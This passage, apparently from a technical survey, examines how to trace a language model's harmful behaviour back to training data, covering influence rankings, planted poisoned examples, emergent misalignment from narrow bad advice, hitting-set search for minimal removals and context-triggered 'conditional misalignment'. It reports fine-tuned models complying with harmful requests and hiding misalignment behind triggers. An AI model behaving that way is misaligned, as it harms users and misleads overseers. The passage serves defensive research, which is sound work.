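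The most influential examples are hard to identify by reading them. One of them contained advice to a customer service representative to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential contained a recommendation of a free beginners' course for an engineer with 14 years of experience who had asked for advanced ones. A language model rated the examples on qualities such as wrongness, overconfidence and potential for harm. Wrongness and overconfidence were moderately correlated with influence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence.

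The ranking also depends on the model. Paulo and colleagues tried ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All of them became misaligned when trained on the same data, but the examples that mattered most differed between models. Rankings from runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 on a similar dataset of bad advice about cars, and some correlations were negative on career and educational advice. Scores from other models still helped to filter OLMo's data, but generally less than OLMo's own scores. Correlations were no higher within a model family than between families, so an investigator can't count on a smaller model from the same family to choose what to remove.

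### Finding planted examples

Many evaluations of influence methods skip the retraining. Researchers instead mix a few known harmful examples into clean data, fine-tune a model on the mixture, and check whether the method ranks the planted examples highest. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called RepT this way. RepT builds a vector for each training example and each harmful test answer by combining the activations at the end of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first word of the response. It then ranks the training examples by how similar their vectors are to the harmful answer's vector.

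In one test, the data consisted of 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 planted harmful requests with compliant answers. Across the three models tested, between 96.6% and 99.2% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were planted ones, compared with 10% to 23% for ordinary influence functions.

In these experiments, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on clean data alone, and to 100% when the planted examples were included. The 250 planted examples together are therefore a removal set for any threshold between these rates. This does not show that removing RepT's top 250 would work, since that list misses between two and nine planted examples on average on the three models. Li and colleagues did not retrain without the listed examples, so we can't tell from their results whether the missed ones would be enough to sustain the behaviour.

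High precision is even weaker evidence that the listed set is minimal. The researchers chose to plant 250 examples. If 50 of them were enough to produce the harmful answers, a method that listed all 250 would still have perfect precision, although 200 would be unnecessary. Removing 220 might also be enough to stop the behaviour. Precision can't be used to detect either case, because it counts all planted examples as equally responsible.

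Planted examples are also easier to find than the examples that cause a behaviour. Harmful requests look quite different from ordinary instructions, so a method can find them by resemblance without measuring their effect on training. Paulo and colleagues trained on equal parts good and bad career advice. WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, while EK-FAC did so 91.71% of the time. Yet removing EK-FAC's top 20% reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top 20%, even though only EK-FAC's included any good advice.

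Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a similar comparison with more methods. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The activation method in the table compares the change that fine-tuning made to the network's activations on a training example with the change it made on questions that bring out the behaviour. The probe is a simple classifier trained on activations.

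| Ranking method | Share of removed examples that were planted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| True labels | 100% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the planted examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. The six-point gap is about four standard errors for samples of 800 answers, though differences between training runs may explain part of it. The bottom of the table suggests that not every planted example has to be removed, because the judge missed 163 of them and the retrained model still gave no misaligned answers. With a threshold of 5%, the probe's list is also a removal set, although it left 1,417 pieces of risky advice in the data.

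Kowal and colleagues got better results from influence functions on four other mixtures, each half misaligned: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong answers to arithmetic problems. A judge scored the retrained models for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced the score substantially in every case, and ranking by influence on the "evil" direction worked better than ranking by ordinary influence. The fastest version, which only measures how strongly a text activates the direction, sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mixture, where wrong sums look little like evil answers.

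Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the score rose at least tenfold, from about 1. A small part of the planted half was therefore enough to produce the trait, so the full planted half was far from minimal.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

An investigator usually starts with an unexpected behaviour and no list of the training examples that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines such a case in OLMo 2 7B. One stage of its training used 378,000 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer one answer in each pair. The model refused harmful requests before this stage, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction. For example, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied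 95% of the time when the request included "no more than 50 words".

The researchers collected 150 prompts that showed the change and averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched this average. In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a questionable request and the rejected answer refused.

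Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs in the activation ranking, about 8% of the data, cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. This was more than a language-model judge or a gradient-based ranking achieved, although both did better when the fewest pairs were removed. The activation ranking cost about $30 to compute once the researchers had collected the prompts, while the gradients cost $320 and the judge $500. Keeping the top pairs but swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut the rate by 78%, so correction did more than removal, as it had with relabelled text. The swap also slightly reduced the model's score on mathematics problems.

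The largest reduction in harmful answers, 84%, came from removing whole sources. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training pairs, and the researchers dropped every pair that included an answer from any of four of them. This caused no significant loss in mathematics. The four models to drop differed between rankings, and the best choice came from a variant that compared each pair with each of the 150 prompts separately instead of with their average. With only twenty sources, an investigator could skip the rankings and run a full deletion pass by retraining.

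Filtering the training data hardly changes other behaviours. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo 3 model on 25,000 conversations and studied seven behaviours that appeared, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the top 10% or 25% of conversations according to several rankings. Except for refusals, this generally reduced the behaviour no more than removing conversations at random. Only about 0.2% of the conversations contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use it less. Even when they deleted all the bold markers from the training data, the model used bold in as many answers as before.

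The reason may be that the habits did not come from particular conversations. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, all seven habits except refusal appeared, some more weakly. The two datasets share no examples, so if each is harmful by itself and the test is monotone, any removal set must include examples from both. A list of conversations about feelings would miss most of these. Rosser and Lee suspect that the partly trained model had already learned to act as an assistant, with all the associated habits, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this out. The background would then be so close to producing the behaviour that small harmful sets would exist throughout the data. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) similarly reports that no small subset of the examples was critical to learning the concepts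 that networks form internally.

Refusal was different. Rosser and Lee found that removing the top-ranked conversations reduced refusals, and that adding the top 25% to the coding problems, which had not produced the habit by themselves, brought it back. The second test is useful whenever a ranking seems to work, because removal alone could reduce a behaviour by damaging the training in general. This happened once in their experiments, when a filtered model appeared to have lost one habit but had also lost the others and behaved like the model before fine-tuning.

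When a behaviour is spread through the data, a removal set may have to be very large, but removing that much data doesn't always make the model worse at conversation. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 and a score for multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67. Training on just the 5% ranked safest by the fastest method gave an "evil" score of 0.8 and the same conversation score of 67.

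An investigator with a reliable ranking of the training examples can use retraining to find how many of the top-ranked ones to remove. If removing more examples never brings the behaviour back, a binary search finds the smallest number that is enough to stop it. For 5,900 examples this takes 13 tests, or 156 fine-tuning runs at twelve per test, compared with 70,800 for the deletion pass. Retraining confirms that removing this set stops the behaviour, but the set may include high-ranked examples that make no difference once the others are gone. The investigator can find these by putting examples back and retraining, which is only practical in blocks when the set has hundreds of members.

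## Listing all minimal sets and choosing the smallest removal

The smallest set of examples whose removal stops the harm may not be near the top of any ranking, because some examples can substitute for others. An investigator who removes examples in ranked order until the harm stops may therefore remove more than necessary. Finding the smallest set requires knowing which combinations of examples produce the harm, and a single minimal harmful set is only one of those combinations.

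Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on four groups of data. Groups 1 and 2 each contain the recipe for a dangerous chemical, and groups 3 and 4 each train the model to comply with dangerous requests. The model gives out the recipe exactly when its training data includes at least one group from each pair, so nine of the sixteen subsets are harmful. The minimal harmful sets are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, and the minimal removal sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. This reverses the whale example, where two minimal axiom sets gave four repairs.

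A deletion pass that starts with group 1 returns {2, 4}. Both groups are necessary within that set, but removing either or both from the full data doesn't prevent the harmful output, because {1, 3} is still there.

Scores for single groups don't help either. Removing any one group has no effect, so a score based on single removals is zero for all four. The groups also play interchangeable roles, so any scoring method that depends only on a group's role gives all four the same score. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} then have the same total, although only the first stops the harm when removed.

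### Reiter's hitting-set tree

Reiter's 1987 paper includes a procedure that finds every diagnosis and looks for conflict sets only as it needs them. It builds a tree in which each node stands for a set H of removed components:

1. Start with a node at which H is empty.
2. At each node, run the harm test on everything outside H. If the answer is no, H is a removal set, and the branch ends there.
3. If the answer is yes, shrink the remaining components to a harmful set M and label the node with it. Any removal set that contains H must also contain a member of M, so draw one branch for each member and add that member to H.
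4. Work through the tree level by level. Skip a node if its set contains a removal set already found, or if another node has the same set.

If an earlier label shares no members with H, the procedure reuses that label instead of running another search. The table shows the tree for the four data groups.

| Removed | Remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | harmful, label {1, 3} |
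| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | harmful, label {2, 3} |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | harmful, label {1, 4} |
| 1, 2 | 3, 4 | harmless, so {1, 2} is a removal set |
| 1, 3 | 2, 4 | harmful, label {2, 4} |
| 3, 4 | 1, 2 | harmless, so {3, 4} is a removal set |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | skip, contains {1, 2} |
| 1, 3, 4 | 2 | skip, contains {3, 4} |

The tree finds every minimal removal set. Any such set R must contain a member of the first label, and one branch corresponds to that member. The label at the next node shares no members with H, the set of components chosen so far on the path, so R must contain another component from that label, which gives the next branch. The path ends when H is itself a removal set. Every member of H is in R, and R is minimal, so H equals R. Because the search goes level by level, it reaches the smallest removal sets first.

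With a deletion pass for shrinking, producing the table takes 18 tests, some of them repeats. Testing all sixteen subsets would have been simpler. The tree is worthwhile only with more components, since each added component doubles the number of subsets.

Reiter did not require the labels to be minimal. If a later label was a proper subset of an earlier one, a pruning rule cut the branches for the earlier label's extra members. In *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis*, Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) showed that this rule can lose diagnoses. Their example has five conflict sets: {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d} and {b}. The minimal hitting sets are {a, b} and {b, c}.

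The first label, {a, b}, gives one branch for a and one for b. The search reaches the set {a, b} along the a branch and records it as a diagnosis. When it reaches the same set along the b branch, it skips the node as a duplicate. Deeper in the tree it finds the conflict {b}, a proper subset of the first label, so it cuts the a branch. This removes the recorded diagnosis, and because the search skipped the duplicate, only {b, c} is left.

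Greiner and colleagues replaced the tree with a graph in which a node can have several parents. Both routes to {a, b} now lead to one node, which the search keeps as long as either route remains. They also stated explicitly that the search must relabel a node when it finds the smaller conflict. Otherwise, with the conflicts {a, b}, {a} and {b}, finding {b} cuts the branch for a, and finding {a} cuts the branch for b, leaving no branches.

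The error can occur only when one label is a proper subset of another, so a search that always returned minimal sets would never trigger it. Searches on neural models aren't guaranteed to return minimal sets, because their harm tests are noisy and may not be monotone. Anyone who applies the tree to training data or prompts therefore needs the corrected version.

### Alternating between candidates and missed sets

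The tree lists every minimal removal set, but an investigator may want only the smallest one. Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues (2011), in *Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems*, study problems in which the sets to hit are too numerous to write down. They assume a procedure, called an oracle, that takes a candidate H and either confirms that it hits every set or returns one that it misses. For a harmful output, the harm test and a shrinking procedure together form the oracle. The search keeps a growing list of harmful sets and alternates between two steps:

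1. Compute a smallest hitting set H for the list so far.
2. Remove H and run the harm test. If the output is harmless, stop. If it is harmful, shrink what remains to a minimal harmful set, add it to the list and return to step 1.

The final H is a smallest removal set. With a monotone test, any removal set has to hit every harmful set on the list, so none can be smaller than H, and the last test shows that H works. This argument holds even if the harmful sets on the list aren't minimal, but smaller sets are preferable because they rule out more candidates.

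In the four-group example, the first three rounds could produce {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 4}. Three pairs hit all of these: {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 3}. If the solver proposes {1, 2} or {3, 4}, the search ends without finding {2, 4}. If it proposes {1, 3}, the test finds {2, 4}, and the next candidate works.

This search can save a lot of work when there are many minimal harmful sets. Twenty copies of the whale example joined end to end have more than a million minimal axiom sets, but two deletions are enough to repair them. No candidate can have more than two members, and none can occur twice, because each time a candidate fails, the search adds a set that the candidate misses. The 80 axioms in the joined example have 3,241 subsets with at most two members, so the search tries at most 3,241 candidates.

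Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that the oracle is fast, so their algorithm first tries to improve a known hitting set by swapping members and computes an exact solution as rarely as possible. With training data, the oracle is the slower part, because one call takes many fine-tuning runs, while a modern solver can often handle the hitting-set problem on an ordinary computer. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends such solvers for the related task of finding the smallest set of input features that fixes a trained network's decision. Computing the sets of features whose change would alter the decision, and then finding a smallest set that hits them all, is often faster than a direct search. But in that task the components are parts of one input, so no test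 requires retraining.

Removing the fewest groups may not do the least damage to the model. Gamba and colleagues give each clause its own weight and use the alternation in the opposite direction, hitting correction sets to find the unsatisfiable subset with the lowest total weight. Weights work equally well for removals. If groups 3 and 4 contain most of the data that makes the model helpful, a developer would give them large weights, and the search would return {1, 2}.

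A false "no" verdict ends the search with a removal that doesn't work, but further tests of that removal can reveal the error. A false "yes" can add a harmless set to the list, and every later candidate then has to hit that set unnecessarily. No later step exposes this error, so each set needs confirmation before it is added.

### One removal for several harmful outputs

A model usually has more than one harmful output to fix. Suppose the model in the example also insults its users whenever group 3 is in the data. The smallest removals for the recipe are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the smallest for the insults is {3}. An investigator who treats the outputs separately might remove {1, 2} for the recipe and {3} for the insults, which is three groups, although removing just {3, 4} would stop both outputs.

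The remedy is to pool the minimal harmful sets for all the outputs and hit the whole collection. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2017), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets*, do this by alternation. They check each candidate against the observations in turn, and the first one that it fails to explain supplies the missed conflict. The alternative is to list all the diagnoses for each observation and then look for those that work for every one, which can be hopeless. In a family of faulty formulas that they constructed, all but one of the observations has

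4ᵏ + 4^⌊k/2⌋ + 4^⌈k/2⌉ + 1

diagnoses, where k sets the size of the formula. For k = 8 that is 66,049, and exactly one of them explains all the observations. Within ten minutes per problem, two programs that listed diagnoses separately finished 177 and 185 of 1,140 problems. The alternating search solved all of them, the largest in about a tenth of a second. Ignatiev and colleagues designed the family to expose this weakness, so the gap will usually be smaller.

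*Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2025) shows how combining separate lists of diagnoses can go wrong. In its example, a short C program should print the largest of three numbers, but all three of its conditions are wrong, and it fails three tests. One existing tool, which ranks diagnoses by how many tests they explain, chose a pair of correct lines that read the input and print a result. Another combines the lists in every possible way, and its 1,297 diagnoses include the right one. The paper's tool puts all the tests into a single optimisation problem. It found faults in 15% more C programs than an adaptation of the alternating search, but on circuits it was generally slower and succeeded in 6% fewer cases.

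For a neural model, checking a candidate removal against more harmful outputs takes little extra compute. The investigator retrains the model once without the candidate and can then test it on every problematic prompt. If the investigator saves each retrained model, later searches can also use its results on all the prompts.

### Predicting the results of retraining

Even an efficient search requires a lot of retraining. A datamodel, which is a model fitted to predict a network's behavior from the subset of data used to train it, could reduce the amount. The investigator retrains on a sample of subsets, measures the outcome each time, fits the datamodel to those results, and uses it to predict the outcomes for the remaining subsets.

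Let zᵢ be 1 if group i is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. A linear datamodel predicts

θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … ,

so each group makes the same contribution whatever else is present. Fitted by least squares to all sixteen subsets of the four-group example, it gives every group a weight of 3/8, with θ₀ = −3/16. Its prediction for every pair is then 9/16. With a threshold of one half, it classes all six pairs as harmful and implies that a removal must take three groups, when two are enough.

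*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) proves that summing fixed scores has the same limit. Influence functions and similar methods become linear datamodels if an investigator computes the scores once and adds them up for different subsets. Recomputing the scores after each removal avoids this. Once group 1 is gone, removing group 2 would stop the harm, so group 2's score rises while the scores of groups 3 and 4 stay at zero. With three copies of each ingredient, though, it would take at least two removals to change any score.

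The paper, published in October, writes the two basic patterns as formulas. If an outcome requires groups 1, 2 and 3 together, its formula is z₁z₂z₃, which is 1 only when all three are present. If any one of the three is enough, the formula is 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃), which is 0 only when all three are absent. The four-group example combines them:

v(z) = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄).

Multiplied out, this has nine terms, the longest of which involves all four groups. A datamodel with a separate coefficient for every combination would need 2ᵈ of them for d groups, or about 16.8 million for 24 groups. Tensor network datamodels use the fact that the unexpanded formula is short. One version is a sum of R products,

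v̂(z) = Σᵣ ∏ⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ),

with one factor per group in each product. This takes 2dR numbers, and the four-group formula needs only R = 4. The other version multiplies a chain of small matrices, one for each group, and is most compact when interchangeable groups are next to each other in the chain.

The main experiment trained a small transformer from scratch on each sampled subset of 24 groups. The network had to apply a sequence of additions to a starting number. Each sequence used two operations that the network could learn only from particular groups, three for each operation. The ideal formula therefore has the same form as in the four-group example, with three alternatives instead of two. The outcome was the log probability of the correct final answer. The table's first two columns give the squared error on new random subsets relative to the spread of the outcomes. The last column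 gives the typical error of datamodels fitted to 1,024 subsets when predicting the effect of removing all three groups that teach one operation.

| Datamodel | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets | Error for joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.74 |
| With pairs of groups | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.13 |
| Best other non-tensor method | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.10 |
| Tensor network, sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.94 |
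| Tensor network, chain | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.40 |

Both tensor networks did better with 512 subsets than any other method did with 1,024. Doubling the data hardly helped the linear datamodel because its linear form was wrong.

The joint removals correspond to removing {1, 2} in the example, and the gain was smaller for them. An error of 1.40 in log probability is a factor of about four in probability. The choice of training subsets may explain part of this. Each group had an even chance of being included, so a typical subset contained about twelve groups, whereas removing three leaves 21. Only about one random subset in 7,200 is that large, so a sample of 1,024 will usually have none. An investigator who plans to use a datamodel for removals should add some nearly complete subsets to the sample.

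The advantage also depends on how strongly the groups interact. Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on different sets of facts about sport and music. A single tensor network explained 67% of the variance on new subsets, compared with 58% for the linear datamodel. On a news-classification task, however, simpler methods did better at several sample sizes.

None of these outcomes was a harmful behaviour, but the same method could stand in for the harm test. The investigator would measure the harm rate p(S) for a few hundred subsets, fit a datamodel to the results, and count a subset as harmful if its predicted rate reached the threshold t. The hitting-set search could then run on predictions alone. With 24 groups, a computer could predict the rate for all 16.8 million subsets.

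The datamodel's predictions can be wrong, so the investigator still needs to test the candidate removal by retraining. If the harm persists, the investigator adds the new measurement to the sample, refits the datamodel and searches again. The proof that a removal is the smallest can still hold when a datamodel suggested the harmful sets on the list, as long as those sets really are harmful, which retraining can confirm.

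### Adding pairs to influence scores

Influence functions need no sample of retrained models, and a correction for pairs makes them less blind to redundancy. For the four groups, let rᵢ be 1 if group i is removed. The formula becomes

v = (1 − r₁r₂)(1 − r₃r₄) = 1 − r₁r₂ − r₃r₄ + r₁r₂r₃r₄.

No group appears alone, so removing a single group has no effect. But r₁r₂ appears and r₁r₃ does not, so a score for each pair would distinguish {1, 2} from {1, 3}.

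Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, a paper from May, derive such a score. The ordinary derivation estimates how far the parameters move when a group R is removed, then assumes that the behaviour φ changes in proportion. Heo's version keeps the estimated move but also allows for the curvature of φ. With I(z) as the influence score of example z, the estimated change in φ is

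−(1/n) Σ I(z) + (1/2n²) Σ κ(y, z).

The first sum is over the examples in R, and the second is over all pairs of them. The term κ(y, z) equals u_yᵀ H_φ u_z, where u_z = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂) is the direction the parameters move when z is removed, and H_φ is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. If φ curves upward, κ is positive when two examples move the parameters in similar directions.

Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of retraining for six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. They chose groups of similar examples, for which simple sums work worst. The corrected estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in every case, up to 0.67 higher than the simple sum's. An earlier correction, which refined the estimated change in parameters, was unstable.

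They also used the method to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting models averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 57.3 for models trained on examples chosen by simple sums and 63.0 for those trained on randomly chosen examples. Scoring examples while ignoring redundancy was therefore worse than choosing at random. However, they compared the method with real retraining effects only on small models, and it still relies on an approximate Hessian.

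Pair scores also have a limit that better approximations won't remove. If three groups supply the recipe instead of two, the first factor becomes 1 − r₁r₂r₃. Removing any two of them changes nothing, so every pair of these groups also scores zero.

Choosing data to remove also differs from choosing data to train on, because a removal has to take all near-copies, whereas a good training set avoids them. Tailor and colleagues begin with a score suited to removal, which measures how much more uncertain the model becomes about an answer when a subset is withheld. Choosing examples one at a time by this score is not guaranteed to give a good result, so they switch to measuring how much uncertainty a subset resolves when the model trains on it alone. Choosing one at a time then achieves at least 63% of the best possible score, but the new score favours variety. In the four-group example, it would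 tend to choose one source of the recipe and one source of compliance, such as {1, 3}. That is a minimal harmful set, but removing it would not prevent the harmful output.

### The cost of redundancy

With a great deal of redundancy, even the smallest removal is very large. Suppose that the harm test is monotone and that every subset of k examples out of n is enough to produce the harm. A removal must then leave at most k − 1 examples, so it has to take at least

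n − k + 1

of them. If any two of four groups were enough, for instance, a removal would need three groups, one more than in the recipe example. If no smaller subset is harmful, removing any n − k + 1 examples is also sufficient.

If every 5% subset of the bad career advice were harmful, as the random ones were, the smallest sufficient removal would be 5,900 − 295 + 1 = 5,606 examples. The number of minimal harmful sets would have more than 500 digits. No search could list them all, but in this uniform case the formula gives the size of the removal without a list.

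The career-advice data don't fit that case exactly. Paulo and colleagues tested only some of the 5% subsets, and the rates varied so much that the lowest, about 20%, falls below a 30% threshold. At that threshold, removing 5,605 examples can be enough, so the bound does not hold.

With a lower threshold, such as 15%, all the 5% subsets tested would count as harmful. The bound might then hold, but testing more random subsets couldn't prove it. If 100 random subsets all proved harmful, an investigator could be 95% confident that at least 97% of subsets of that size are. But the subset left after a removal isn't random, because the investigator chooses what to leave and would look for one of the exceptions.

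Tests of particular subsets support a weaker bound. If the test is monotone and several harmful sets have no examples in common, a removal must take at least one example from each. Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data. If a random tenth gives a rate of about 45%, the lowest tenth should have given about 25%. With a threshold of 20%, all ten tenths are harmful, so a removal needs at least ten examples. The true minimum could lie almost anywhere between ten examples and the whole dataset.

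### Full enumeration on training data

No published study appears to have listed all the minimal harmful sets, or all the minimal removals, for a neural model's training data. Existing methods usually look for one set. For example, *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets* (Han and Ghosh, 2020) searches for a minimal set of training samples whose removal would change a given decision, and uses it to detect poisoned data and explain loan decisions. Finding one such set doesn't show how many others exist or whether any of them is smaller.

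Another experiment by Heidari and colleagues comes closest to a full enumeration. They trained a small transformer on each of the 256 subsets of eight data groups, measured its performance on the addition task, and used the results to check the datamodels' predictions. With a threshold on performance, one could also read every minimal set directly from these results.

An equivalent experiment on a harmful behaviour is feasible. If an investigator sorted the career advice into eight clusters and used twelve fine-tuning runs per subset, testing all 256 subsets would take 3,072 runs, far fewer than a deletion pass over individual examples. The minimal harmful sets would be the harmful subsets with no harmful proper subset, and the smallest removal would be the clusters outside the largest harmless subset. The results would also include 1,024 pairs of subsets that differ by one cluster. Any pair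 in which the smaller subset is harmful and the larger one isn't would show that the harm test is not monotone.

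## When adding material undoes the harm

The duality theorem and the guarantee of a smallest removal that follows from it depend on the harm test being monotone, meaning that adding components to a harmful set never makes it harmless. A single harmful set contained in a larger harmless set is enough to show that the test is not monotone.

### Checking nested sets

To show that adding material undoes the harm, the larger set has to contain everything in the smaller one, and many experiments with mixed data don't meet this condition. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained each model on 6,000 examples and varied the share of incorrect ones. Misalignment appeared once that share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. But because the total was fixed, mixtures with more correct examples also had fewer incorrect ones, and removing harmful examples can stop the harm even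 if the test is monotone.

The filtered datasets of Paulo and colleagues are nested. Dropping the least influential fifth of the bad career advice raised the misalignment rate from 45% to almost 55%. If a dataset counts as harmful when that rate exceeds 50%, the remaining 4,720 examples are harmful but the full set is not. Chance and shorter training are unlikely to explain the rise, since Paulo and colleagues ran training twelve times on each filtered dataset and restoring the number of updates made little difference.

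A nested pair is a violation only when the threshold t is above the larger set's rate but no higher than the smaller set's. At t = 30%, both of these sets count as harmful, so there is no violation. An investigator who wants to explain the full dataset's misalignment has to choose a t below 45%, since otherwise there is no harm to explain. This pair would therefore not disturb the search. But examples that hold the rate down could still cause violations among smaller sets whose rates are near t.

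If a test has any violation, it has one in which the two sets differ by a single component. Adding the missing components to the smaller set one at a time takes the verdict from yes to no, so at least one addition must change it from yes to no, and the sets before and after that addition form a violation. A complete check therefore only has to compare pairs that differ by one component, but n components have n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ such pairs, which is 1,024 for eight clusters and about 10.5 million for twenty.

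With more components, an investigator can look for violations among the tests a search has already run. In the phone-number example, repeated deletion first finds {b, c} harmless and later finds {c} harmful, which is a violation. It also helps to run a few extra tests without the components most likely to suppress the harm, such as refusals, corrections and the examples with the lowest influence scores. A single wrong verdict can look like a violation, so both sets in the pair need retesting. Finding no violation in a sample of pairs doesn't prove there are none.

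### Safety data that suppress the harm

Developers often add safety data to a training set to prevent harm. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured how well this works. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 5,400 harmful examples from one of four domains, then repeated the training with increasing amounts of safe data mixed in. Each mixture contained the full harmful set for its domain.

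Kaczér and colleagues took the safe data from a public collection of harmless requests and answers. They chose the examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. None of these misaligned models had been trained on the domain under test. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions unrelated to the training data.

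| Safe data added | Insecure code | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| 1% (54 examples) | 0.6 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 13.5 |
| 5% (270 examples) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 20% (1,080 examples) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 50% (2,700 examples) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 10%, the three sets of bad advice are harmful alone but harmless when 270 safe examples are added. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the drops are much larger than the nine-point spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found. The 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern, and adding 5% safe examples cut its rate for legal advice from 40.8% to 4.0%.

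Dilution can't explain such a large effect, since harmful examples still make up about 95% of the data. A rise in incoherent answers can't explain it either. Such a rise would have made a model seem safer, because the judge counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent. But with 5% safe data, the share of incoherent answers after training on legal advice fell from 22.7% to 15.0%.

The safe data barely affected the narrow behaviour. When 5% safe data was added, the share of harmful answers went from 22.7% to 21.7% on new legal questions and from 51.7% to 52.4% on medical questions. An investigator who defines the harm as bad legal advice would therefore conclude that the safe data did not undo it, while one who defines it as broad misalignment would conclude that it clearly did.

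Safe data can also undo the harm when it comes after the harmful data. If the order of training is part of the background, this is another nested pair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a misaligned model gave only 0.5% misaligned answers after 35 training steps on correct health information. The recovery can also be partial. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), later training on benign data lowered the misalignment score of an answer about an image from 95 to 55. The answer would no longer count as misaligned at a cut-off of 60, but it still would at 50.

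A harmless verdict may also depend on which questions are in the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. When they added a system prompt with an instruction to format answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure-code data, the rate was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41%.

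The gap was much wider when the researchers mixed insecure code and harmless conversations in one dataset. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% with the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. None of the model's answers to a user bored on a road trip were misaligned, compared with 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip.

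These mixtures vary by proportion, so they don't provide clearly nested pairs, but they show that added data can confine a harm to certain contexts without removing it. When a nested pair seems to violate monotonicity, an investigator should repeat the test with prompts that resemble the harmful data. If the larger set produces harm on those prompts, the violation may disappear once the test includes enough of them.

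### Two harmful examples and a safety example

A small case with two harmful training examples, a and b, and one safety example, s, shows how suppression affects the search. The safety example can offset one harmful example but not both, so the model misbehaves if its data include both a and b, or either one without s.

The harmful sets are {a}, {b}, {a, b} and {a, b, s}. The minimal ones are {a} and {b}, and the only minimal set that hits both is {a, b}, so the classical method removes both a and b. But removing either one is enough, because {b, s} and {a, s} are both harmless. The minimal removal sets are therefore {a} and {b}.

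Removing more can also bring the harm back. Removing a stops it, but removing both a and s leaves b with nothing to offset it. With a monotone test, adding items to a removal set that works never makes it fail, so a developer can safely discard a whole suspicious batch. Here, a developer who discards a batch containing a and s would still have a harmful model.

The order of a search also matters more than before. A single deletion pass that tries removing a, then b, then s puts both harmful examples back, drops only s, and returns {a, b}, although either example alone is harmful. A pass that starts with s and then tries a drops both and returns {b}.

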